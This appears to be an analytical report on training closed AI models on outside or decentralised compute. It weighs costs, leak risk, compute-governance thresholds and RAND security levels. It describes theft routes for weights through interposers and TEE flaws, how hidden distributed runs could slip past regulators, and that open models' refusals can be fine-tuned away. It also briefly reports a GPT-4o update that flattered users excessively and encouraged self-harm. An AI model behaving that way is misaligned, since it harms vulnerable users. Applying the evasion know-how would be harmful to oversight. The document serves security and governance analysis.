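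Owners of H100 and B200 servers rarely have a reason to offer such discounts. SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026, and rental prices have risen since. A company with a protected B200 server to spare can rent it to someone else at the market price.

Epoch AI counts about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power worldwide and thinks a significant fraction may sit idle for long periods. But its count includes Google's and Amazon's own chips, which NVIDIA's attestation doesn't cover, and Epoch AI expects decentralised projects to reach only part of the total.

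A university with idle servers is the best exception. If it doesn't want to rent them out, it might lend them for little more than the cost of electricity. But it would have to lend whole servers, and a site available for only eight hours a night would do a third of the work of one that ran continuously.

### Claims of very large savings

0G Labs, a blockchain company, claims its approach could cut costs by about 95%, far more than these prices suggest. According to MPost's *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026), the company trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025. MPost credits the 95% figure to Forbes and doesn't say what it is measured against.

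If 0G Labs meant the cost of training the same model to the same quality, then with e = 1.5 and s = 1.13, outside compute would have to cost about 3% as much as compute in a data centre. Amazon charges $6.88 per H100-hour, so the outside price would have to be 20 cents, less than an eighth of the cheapest offer on Vast.ai. Without confidential mode, it would be 23 cents.

Even in an ordinary rented data centre, the example run would cost 95% less than the reported $78 million for GPT-4, simply because it is much smaller. MPost contrasts 0G Labs' method with the large GPU clusters of OpenAI, Google and Meta, so the 95% saving may partly reflect a difference in scale, or the price of building a data centre instead of renting machines.

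0G Labs reports that its method communicates 357 times more efficiently than a standard method over 1 Gbit/s links. That makes training over the internet practical, but it doesn't make it cheaper than training in a data centre.

Narahari claims, more modestly, that marketplaces and specialised clouds are often at least 50% cheaper than the largest clouds. This agrees with the listed prices, but it compares on-demand rates. By his figures, spot prices at Amazon and Azure are 60 to 80% below on-demand rates, and prices under multi-year commitments are a third to a half below.

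Cruz's comparison between a $50-an-hour server and a $1.25 GPU covers the cost for one contributor to join a run, whereas a developer has to pay for all the contributors.

### The expected cost of a leak

The expected cost of a leak is its probability multiplied by what the model's secrecy is worth to the developer. Only the extra risk from using outside compute counts, because a model can also leak from a single data centre.

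If each site has a 1% risk of a leak, eight sites have a 7.7% chance of at least one. If the developer's alternative is one data centre with the same 1% risk, using the outside sites adds 6.7 percentage points. If a leak would cost the developer the $3.8 million it spent on training, the added risk has an expected cost of about $260,000, which raises the discount needed for eight sites from 50% to 54%.

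Many closed models are worth far more than they cost to train, because the developer expects to earn money from them. Outside compute could save at most $3.2 million on the example run, and only if the sites supplied their GPUs for free and the developer paid just the fixed costs. If a leak would lose the developer enough money, the risk of one outweighs even that saving.

| Risk per site | Extra chance of a leak with eight sites | Loss at which free GPUs stop being worthwhile |
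|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | about $460 million |
| 1% | 6.7% | about $48 million |
| 5% | 29% | about $11 million |

The risk per site is a guess in every row, and it affects the result more than any hourly price does. For a model worth $100 million, a developer that can't tell whether a site's risk is 0.1% or 5% can't tell whether even free GPUs there would save money.

If a model could help someone build a weapon, a leak would mostly harm people other than the developer. The developer's own losses would therefore understate the harm, and no discount on GPUs could make up for it.

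## Choosing which models and training stages can be sent out

If a leak would cost a developer more than outside machines could save, the developer can still use those machines for part of the training or for a model it doesn't mind sharing.

| What goes outside | What contributors can copy | What stays secret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| a model meant for release | weights, settings, their share of the text | data filters, failed experiments | Covenant-72B |
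| a model kept private until a release date | the same, before the release | the weights, only if no contributor leaks them | – |
| pretraining of an open base model | the base model | later training data and the final weights | INTELLECT-3, in part |
| synthetic data and grading with open models | the tasks and the answers | the developer's own model | SYNTHETIC-2 |

### Models that will be public anyway

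A contributor who copies a model meant for release takes nothing the developer wanted to keep secret. The developer can therefore skip the key broker and the inspections, and can use the gaming cards and AMD chips that attestation excludes. It still has to check for fake work, and it can send out only text it has the right to share.

Open runs are also easier to justify on cost. If we ignore the time sites spend waiting for updates, the discount needed for eight sites falls from 41% to 33% without confidential computing, and Runpod's 39% discount on community H100s would cover the 33%.

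A developer might instead want to keep the model private for a few months, to sell access or to test it. Suppose the example run's developer expects to earn $1 million from a three-month head start. Eight outside sites, each with a 1% risk of a leak, together add 6.7 percentage points to the chance of one, so the expected loss is only about $67,000.

This reasoning fails if the developer is delaying the release for safety reasons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recommends staged release, in which a developer gives partial access first and can change its plans if it sees unexpected uses. If testing showed that the example run's model was dangerous, the developer could cancel the release, but eight sites would already have the weights. Doing the last part of training in-house would keep the finished model from contributors,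 but they would still have earlier copies, probably without refusal training.

### An open base with private later training

A developer can also let outsiders pretrain a base model openly, then do the valuable later training itself. Competitors would then have the same starting point but not the developer's data or its final weights.

The later training can take a lot of computation. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* describes a 106-billion-parameter model that the company built from GLM-4.5-Air, another developer's open model, by fine-tuning it on example answers and then using reinforcement learning. Together, the two stages took two months on a single cluster of 512 H200 chips, including trial runs. That is about 740,000 GPU-hours if the cluster was busy throughout. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H200, so this equals roughly two-thirds of the computation in the whole example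 run.

INTELLECT-3 also moved away from decentralised training. INTELLECT-2 had relied on outside nodes, and in July 2025 the company was still planning another distributed run. The announcement of INTELLECT-3 gives no reason for the change. Epoch AI thinks the run's success is a step towards larger decentralised runs, but the run mainly shows that the software works on a fast local network.

Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-3 with its training code and practice tasks. Another company could follow the same steps and keep the resulting model private. SVDaily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) reports that Prime Intellect sells its training tools to more than 6,000 customers. StartupCafe's *Ce a făcut diferit startupul AI care a devenit unicorn* names Ramp and Zapier among the users and says customers can build AI systems on their own data. These customers have a contract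 with a known supplier, so they are not relying on strangers' machines.

Later training is technically the easiest stage to send out. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, consider it particularly suitable for decentralised work because it needs little communication. But the machines that generate the samples hold the complete weights, and the developer most wants to protect the weights from this stage.

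The developer may not need to pretrain on outside computers either. INTELLECT-2 also started from an open model, QwQ-32B. Prime Intellect had pretrained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, but it built neither later model on it. If a strong open base model already exists, downloading it costs far less than training another.

### Synthetic data, grading and cleaning

The developer can also keep its own model at home and send out supporting work that uses open models. In June 2025, Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) invited anyone with a suitable GPU to help generate training data, with no waiting list or approval. The work went like this:

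1. The company collected tasks in maths, coding and logic from public sources and its own research.
2. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a large open model, wrote out solutions. It was too big for most contributors' machines, so groups of machines each held one stage.
3. Programs checked the answers where a task had a checkable one.
4. Three smaller open models also attempted these tasks, and the share of attempts that succeeded served as a difficulty rating.

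According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 GPUs produced four million solutions, which the company published. At least 736 of those GPUs were H100s or H200s in servers of eight, so much of the computation ran on data-centre hardware.

A closed developer could do the same and keep the results for its own use. Contributors would never receive the developer's weights, but they would see the tasks and solutions and could sell them to a competitor. The tasks might also reveal which skills the developer was working on.

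The developer also needs to know that contributors ran the right model. For SYNTHETIC-2, each machine returned a compact fingerprint of its intermediate results, which a checker could compare with its own. The check detects a swapped model, an altered prompt or less precise arithmetic. It typically took about 4% as much computation as generating the text again, whereas having two machines do everything would double the computation. Prime Intellect reports a false-positive rate of 37 in four million, but does not report how much dishonest work went undetected.

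Synthetic data from open models is less useful to the leading companies, which would often get better data from their own models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A 72-billion-parameter model can benefit more from data generated by a larger open model.

Automated grading is safe to send out when the graded answers come from an open model. If they come from the developer's closed model, a contributor can collect them and train another model to imitate the closed one. The developer would do better to grade those answers itself.

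Sending out data cleaning would save little. Casper and colleagues describe a filter for removing dangerous text that used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. One per cent of the example run is about 4,800 GPU-hours, or $38,000 at Runpod's price. To save that much, the developer would have to show contributors its filtering rules and the text it rejected. Other cleaning methods may need more compute, but a developer with a valuable recipe would still have reason to keep them private.

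### Whether decentralised training suits only models meant for release

Decentralised training isn't necessarily only for open models, although Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Covenant AI all publish theirs. Volunteers have little reason to donate computing power to a model they can't use. Prime Intellect also sees openness as part of its purpose, because it wants companies to build their own models instead of depending on "obscure models hidden behind the APIs" of a few large developers. It can afford to give its models away because it sells computing power and tools, which the company says bring in more than $100 million a year at the current rate.

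Long, of Pluralis, argues that decentralised training isn't financially viable if the weights are made public, because anyone can then run the model without paying the people who trained it. Volunteers donated their time to traditional open-source software, but a large model needs millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He expects that volunteers will never supply enough hardware for the largest models, and that companies will stop giving away costly ones. INTELLECT-3 is partial evidence for his view, since it relied on a base model that somebody else had paid for.

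Long also opposes paying contributors a fixed rate for computation, as a closed developer would probably do. Someone paid by the hour gains nothing from a better model and may send back cheap fake work. He would give contributors a share of the model instead:

1. The network splits the model so that nobody can extract all of it.
2. Contributors earn credentials in proportion to their work.
3. Users buy a credential to run the model, and each credential works once.
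4. When a user spends one, the network issues a new credential to the contributors, who can sell it again.

Pluralis' *A Third Path* presents this as a way to combine the income of a closed model with the open participation of a public one. Anyone could join the training, but the model would stay inside the network.

Pluralis is still some way from meeting Long's standard, which is that extracting the model should take more computing power than training it. In the test reported in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, repairing mismatched stages took as little as 60% of the computing power needed for training. Pluralis doesn't list that paper among the research it built Agora on.

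In May 2026, during the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis reported on its dashboard that outside contributors operated 8% of the network's computing power and Pluralis itself operated the other 92%. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes a later 13-billion-parameter run in September, which tested a way for machines to pass data directly to one another without central trainers. This method reduces the network's dependence on Pluralis, but the run doesn't show that outsiders would contribute in return for ownership.

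The companies with the most valuable closed models have little need for such a network because, as Epoch AI points out, they can afford more efficient data centres of their own. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, they are likely to build sites of several gigawatts before they spread a single training run across many places. Google DeepMind and Meta research decentralised training, but Epoch AI attributes this partly to an interest in reusing older chips and coping with hardware failures.

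The release-only view is therefore right about whole data-parallel runs on strangers' machines, but it is too strong as a general rule. A developer can keep its model closed while outsiders generate data for it, and the drug companies in MELLODDY trained a model that they shared with one another but had no need to publish. No one has yet shown that an open network can train a model that none of its members can take.

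### Models too dangerous to release or leak

A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is unsuitable for open release. Casper and colleagues point out that users can switch off any filter that comes with the weights and, with enough fine-tuning, undo the refusals trained into the model. The developer also can't recall the model once it is released. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but it could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

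A contributor who copies the weights onto an untrusted host can do everything that a public release would have allowed. A stolen copy reaches fewer people than a public download, but someone who steals a dangerous model probably has a use for it. Kryś and colleagues note that running open models at scale still requires specialised hardware that most people can't afford. That barrier is lower for the example run's model, which would fit in 36 GB.

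There are good arguments for openness. The release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model. Kryś and colleagues argue that wider access could prevent a few companies or governments from gaining too much power. Long compares access to AI with access to the internet and worries that companies could refuse it to anyone they chose. Kryś and colleagues also suggest judging a model by its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. By that test, a developer could reasonably publish a 72-billion-parameter model that is weaker than those already public.

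These arguments don't justify training a dangerous model on untrusted machines, because if a thief keeps the stolen copy private, researchers can't study it and the public can't use it. If a model's marginal risk is low enough that a leak would be acceptable, the developer could usually publish the model and gain the benefits of release too.

A developer might be able to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training done on outside computers by filtering the relevant text from the pretraining data and teaching that material later on its own machines. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, but also a test in which it was ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering is harder for hacking skills, which overlap with ordinary programming. Models also learn most of their core knowledge in pretraining, so the private stage might have to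 be long.

### Rules that assume a few visible data centres

Some AI laws apply only above a certain amount of training compute. Regulators can enforce them more easily if large runs happen in large data centres, which are visible on satellite images and use a lot of power. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated what it would cost a developer to cross three thresholds using only small sites. In the estimate, each site has a 100 Mbit/s connection and no more computing power than 16 H100s, the level above which a proposed international agreement would require registration. Training can take up to two years.

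| Threshold (operations) | Where it comes from | Sites | Hardware cost | Central run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | ban in the proposed agreement | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column is lower in the bigger runs because small sites have too little memory for a model of the ideal size, so the developer has to overtrain a smaller one. The table gives weak support for Rahman's conclusion that distributed training could match current frontier models, because the $3.8 billion network would produce a model about as good as one trained centrally with GPT-4's compute. The simulation also relies on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so the estimates for thousands of sites are the least certain.

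The example run uses about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is below all three thresholds, so under the proposed agreement governments would allow it but monitor it. Each site's eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, so the owners would have to register. A site with seven B200s would fall just under the registration limit.

Rahman considers a developer that owns every site. If the developer used strangers' machines instead, any contributor could report it, and Rahman counts whistleblowing among the most effective ways to catch illegal training. Training on untrusted computers is therefore a poor way to hide a run from a government. Most existing community runs advertise for contributors, so regulators can find them easily.

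Responsibility for a community run may be harder to assign. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network with no central operator would have no off-switch, although no project had reached that stage by 2025. Regulators could still order Pluralis to stop admitting machines to Agora. But if Pluralis's plan for jointly owned models succeeded, nobody could hand over the complete weights for inspection.

Watching internet traffic would probably not expose a hidden run. Rahman calculates that a site needs less than 40 Mbit/s, below the average upload speed of an American household, and that it can disguise its traffic. Cloud companies could look for customers who split a run between several providers, but they would have to share information with each other. Confidential computing would make this harder by hiding the program from the cloud company. A regulator could instead ask the developer for attestation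 reports, if it could check what the approved software did.

Rahman favours a registry of AI chips that also records how much memory they have, because a site's memory limits the size of the model it can train. A trusted server could also help verify a chip's location by sending it a challenge and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within one millisecond must be less than 150 km from the server. Kryś and colleagues write that export controls on chips remain useful, because training with less communication doesn't reduce the number of chips needed.

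Epoch AI expects training runs over the internet to stay behind the frontier for the rest of the decade, so rules aimed at large data centres should still cover the most capable models. But chips and training methods keep improving, so a run too small for those rules to cover will produce a more capable model each year.

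## Comparing a combined design with the security levels

A developer that still wants outside sites to train a closed model would combine every practical protection. In the example run, it would admit only eight vetted organisations. Each would buy one server with eight B200s and a processor on the developer's approved list, and the manufacturer would ship it straight to a data centre guarded by an outside security firm. An inspector would seal the case and fit a tamper sensor. The developer would run the key broker, which would check each server's report and location in every round. A gateway at each site would pass traffic only to and from the developer's address. The organisations would own the servers but could enter the room only with an escort.

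### The seven questions

1. *What is readable on each machine, and when?* Throughout the run, the weights, text and program are readable only inside the processor and the GPUs. The size of the updates still gives something away, since 72 GB at 8 bits per weight means 72 billion weights.
2. *Who can touch it?* The data centre's technicians and guards can, and so can the contributor's staff when someone escorts them. A government could order the operator to let its agents in.
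3. *Which attackers must the plan withstand?* The target is OC3 attackers for two years.
4. *Who would have to collude?* A guard and a technician at one site could open a server together. Someone with a software attack on the processor might need only an administrator's login.
5. *What does secrecy depend on if the owner is hostile?* It depends on the chips, which a cheap circuit board can defeat, as TEE.fail showed, and on the guards, who have to keep such equipment out.
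6. *What would a theft look like?* Opening the case would set off the sensor, and the gateway would block a 36 GB transfer to a strange address. But the encrypted weights travel over the internet, where someone on the route could record them. The key that opens them is only 32 bytes long, so a thief who extracted it could carry it out on a slip of paper.
7. *What could the developer do afterwards?* It could cut off the site and change the keys, which would save very little near the end of the run.

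### SL3: nearly within reach

The table compares the design with RAND's main SL3 requirements. The costs are based on assumptions of $200 a month per kilowatt for data-centre space, 14 kW per server and $250,000 a year for each security engineer.

| Requirement | Result | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that no other organisation uses | met | each server runs only the training program |
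| Guarded rooms, hourly sweeps for intruders, monthly sweeps for hidden devices | possible at a cost | about $270,000 a year for space at eight sites, plus the sweeps |
| Critical security updates within a week | possible at a cost | a late site gets no keys, and the run loses an eighth of its computing power |
| Several people, including a senior executive, approve full copies of the weights | possible | one advance approval for about 54,000 copies |
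| Suppliers with access are as secure as the developer | possible at a cost | every contributor and data-centre operator has to reach SL3 or lose access |
| A security team of 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger | possible at a cost | at least $6 million a year |
| No outside service has access to the weights | depends on the chips | the contributor has access if the TEE fails |
| Two independent security layers | probably not met | the chips depend on the guards |

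About 6,700 rounds at eight sites produce about 54,000 copies. RAND lets a developer approve a fixed number of copies in advance, but it intended this for events such as setting up a new data centre, so approving 54,000 stretches the rule.

The security team alone would cost more per year than the $3.8 million of computing. The design therefore makes sense only for a developer that already employs such a team to protect its own data centre.

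The requirement for two independent layers is the hardest to meet. RAND defines an independent layer as one that should still protect the weights when every other layer has failed. If tests show that one layer fails, the system does not meet the requirement.

If someone found another software flaw like the one in AMD's Milan processors, an administrator at the site could read the weights. The gateway would still block the administrator from sending them out, provided that the administrator couldn't reprogram it, and the guards might find a disk being carried out of the building.

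If the guards fail instead, the owner can open the server and fit an interposer, which defeats the chips' security too. Only the guards might be enough on their own.

Since RAND's lists are only benchmarks, a security team could reasonably call the design roughly SL3, though with little margin for error.

### SL4: two conflicts with the plan itself

| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
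| Output of about 5% of the weights' size per year | conflicts with the plan | each site sends out 480 TB during the run, about 270,000 times the yearly allowance |
| No third parties near the protected machines | conflicts with the plan | contributors and data-centre technicians are third parties |
| Confidential computing that withstands physical attack | not available | the chip makers exclude such attacks from their guarantees |
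| Source-code audits of all hardware | not available | RAND calls GPUs and network cards a particularly large gap |
| Weights' key created and kept only inside a TEE | possible with a redesign | the broker and the machine that averages the updates would have to run in TEEs too |
| Gateways that can't run arbitrary programs | possible at a cost | special-purpose hardware at eight sites |
| A security team of about 100, ten of them with experience of state attackers | possible at a cost | about $25 million a year |
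| Four independent security layers | not met | the design has one or two |

The two missing technologies would also be a problem in the developer's own building, but the output cap is a problem only when it uses outside sites. RAND's protected area can be as large as a whole data centre, and servers inside it can exchange updates freely because the data never leave. If the same servers are spread over eight buildings, every update counts as output and falls under the cap.

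A contributor could satisfy the ban on third parties only by letting the developer's staff guard and maintain the machine. The developer would then be paying for a server in someone else's data centre.

### SL5 and the task force's standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has published the most detailed plan for the top level, SL5. The group had about 40 members in May 2025, according to *Security*. By March 2026 it had a technical group of 100, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Thiergart and colleagues want a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

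Their standard allows a developer's internal network to span several buildings, as long as it has no connection to the outside world. Links between buildings need at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The most valuable weights are kept in *weight enclaves*, smaller protected areas within this network. Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

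In data-parallel training, each site holds all the weights, so each would be an enclave and couldn't synchronise with the others, even over a private line. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that distributed training may be infeasible under this rule. They also list as an open question whether long-distance links can be made safe against the most capable states.

The standard does allow large transfers on encrypted disks or drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate about reinforcement learning in which couriers carry the gradients between sites once a day. In the example run, daily exchanges would increase the inner steps between synchronisations from 100 to 2,160, which would probably make the model worse. Eight sites would need 2,480 courier round trips over 310 days. At $1,000 each, these would cost about $2.5 million, two-thirds as much as the computing.

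RAND's limits wouldn't allow even that. The limit of 50 GB a month covers data carried on disks as well as data sent over cables, so a single 72 GB update would exceed it. Each disk may also hold at most a hundredth of the weights, which is 0.36 GB for this model, so the update would fill 200 disks.

The SL5 standard also limits each enclave's network output, on the assumption that the model is much larger than anything that has to leave. Where this isn't true, Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls. In the example run, each update is as large as an 8-bit copy of the model.

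The hardware rules conflict with contributors owning the machines. Developers must negotiate security features with chip makers before a design is final, test sample chips before accepting them, and periodically inspect critical parts, for instance with X-rays. A contributor could pay for a server bought this way but could not choose it. The B200 also falls short of the standard, which calls for a GPU that can block its host's access without relying on the processor's TEE.

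The buildings would be expensive too. Rooms need radio shielding and interlocking doors, and two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times. Even encrypted traffic leaving a room that contains an enclave has to run through hardened, alarmed conduit. Eight partners in different cities couldn't realistically lay such conduit between their sites.

### An anonymous open network

| Question | Open to anyone with a protected server | Open to anyone, without attestation |
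|---|---|---|
| Readable assets | none, until the owner attacks the chips | all the weights, the program and a share of the text |
| Who can touch the machine | the owner, alone and for months | the owner, alone and for months |
| Attackers it withstands | amateurs without tools or patience | none |
| Who would have to collude | nobody | nobody |
| What secrecy depends on | the chips | the goodwill of every member |
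| Signs of a theft | none, since a forged report looks genuine | none |
| Response | ask the chip maker to revoke the machine's certificate | block an account whose owner can return under another name |

Without attestation, the network doesn't meet SL1, which requires a developer to keep sensitive data on its own systems and limit access to the employees who need it. Attestation would stop most casual copying, but the network would still fail SL2, which requires guarded data centres that only authorised people can enter. One member with an interposer could expose the whole model.

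The developer could admit only servers that a cloud provider certifies are in its own buildings. A stranger could then rent a protected server from Microsoft and contribute it without having physical access to it. This is much safer, but the developer could rent the same server itself for the same price.

### What developers claim for their own data centres

The combined design should also be compared with the security AI companies achieve on computers they control. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies on the protections their models need as those models become more capable. These policies set requirements, so they are weak evidence of the protections a company has in place.

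Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, uses the company's own AI Safety Levels (ASL), whose numbers don't correspond to RAND's. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, all the company's models continue to get ASL-3 protection, which must now protect against insiders. The policy names RAND's SL4 for the industry as a whole.

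Anthropic previously promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it now argues that some of these protections, including RAND's security levels, make sense only if its competitors adopt them too. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic lists security among the areas where it must improve "quickly and dramatically".

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a standard called Security Level 2+ for models that people could misuse, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* by frontierrisk. The standard consists of RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. In the 2025 version, SL4 was for models that could do all the work of any Google team improving AI, according to iTnews'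 *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have named a RAND level for its data centres. Its post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, published when confidential GPUs were first reaching the market, called for investment in them but warned against expecting them to be flawless.

Lisa Thiergart, co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, gave the most useful overall estimate in her May 2025 talk. She thought most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and a few might have started on SL4. The estimate is more than a year old and the companies may have improved since, but none of the three has publicly claimed to meet SL4 or SL5. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024, and Nevo has proposed a national programme to reach it.

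A training run can't be more secure than the developer's own premises, however well the eight outside sites are guarded. The broker, the machine that averages the updates and the engineers who approve the software are all on those premises, so an attacker who gets in there doesn't need to compromise a contributor. If the developer is at SL2, the run is at SL2 at best.

The companies' position also makes the design's failure at SL4 matter less, because moving the example run to the developer's own computers wouldn't bring it to SL4 this year. A developer can upgrade one building to SL4 over several years, but a run that sends 72 GB updates over the internet will exceed RAND's output cap however much the developer spends.

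### Why the design could be good enough

The design best suits an ordinary commercial model that competitors will probably match within two years. A state is unlikely to make stealing such a model a top priority. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for companies close to automating AI research, and a 72-billion-parameter model like the one in the example run is not close to doing that.

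The developer would mostly worry about criminals, competitors and dishonest employees. To use the known physical attacks, these attackers would have to corrupt a guard and a technician, get past the sensor and extract a key before the broker cut the server off. The researchers who broke these chips had their own machines and no time limit. The design's physical protection could be better than a standard cloud provider's, which meets only SL2.

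The output cap, which the design violates most severely, is also one of RAND's most disputed measures. Some of its specialists considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt work.

If the protections cut the risk of a leak to 0.1% per site, the expected loss from using outside sites would be about $140,000 for a model worth $20 million.

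### Why one guarded room would be better

The developer could instead put the same 64 GPUs, guards and sensors in one rented room and defend one site rather than eight. It would also not need to send updates over the internet, so they would not conflict with the output cap.

The design is unlikely to save money either. Space at the guarded data centres would cost about $380,000 over the 17 months of the slowed run, on top of the $600,000 for vetting and the key broker. For the total to match the price of an ordinary rented run, the contributors would have to supply their GPUs for about $3.50 an hour, 56% less than Runpod charges.

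A university with idle servers might accept that, but those servers have already been on its premises, which breaks the rule that servers come straight from the manufacturer.

If the risk per site were 1% instead of 0.1%, the expected loss on the $20 million model would be about $1.3 million, a third of the computing cost.

National laboratories that pooled their large clusters would have more reason to use the design, since they already have guarded buildings and screened staff. But a model trained on that much hardware would be far more valuable than the one from the example run, and would probably attract the state-backed attackers that SL4 is meant to stop.
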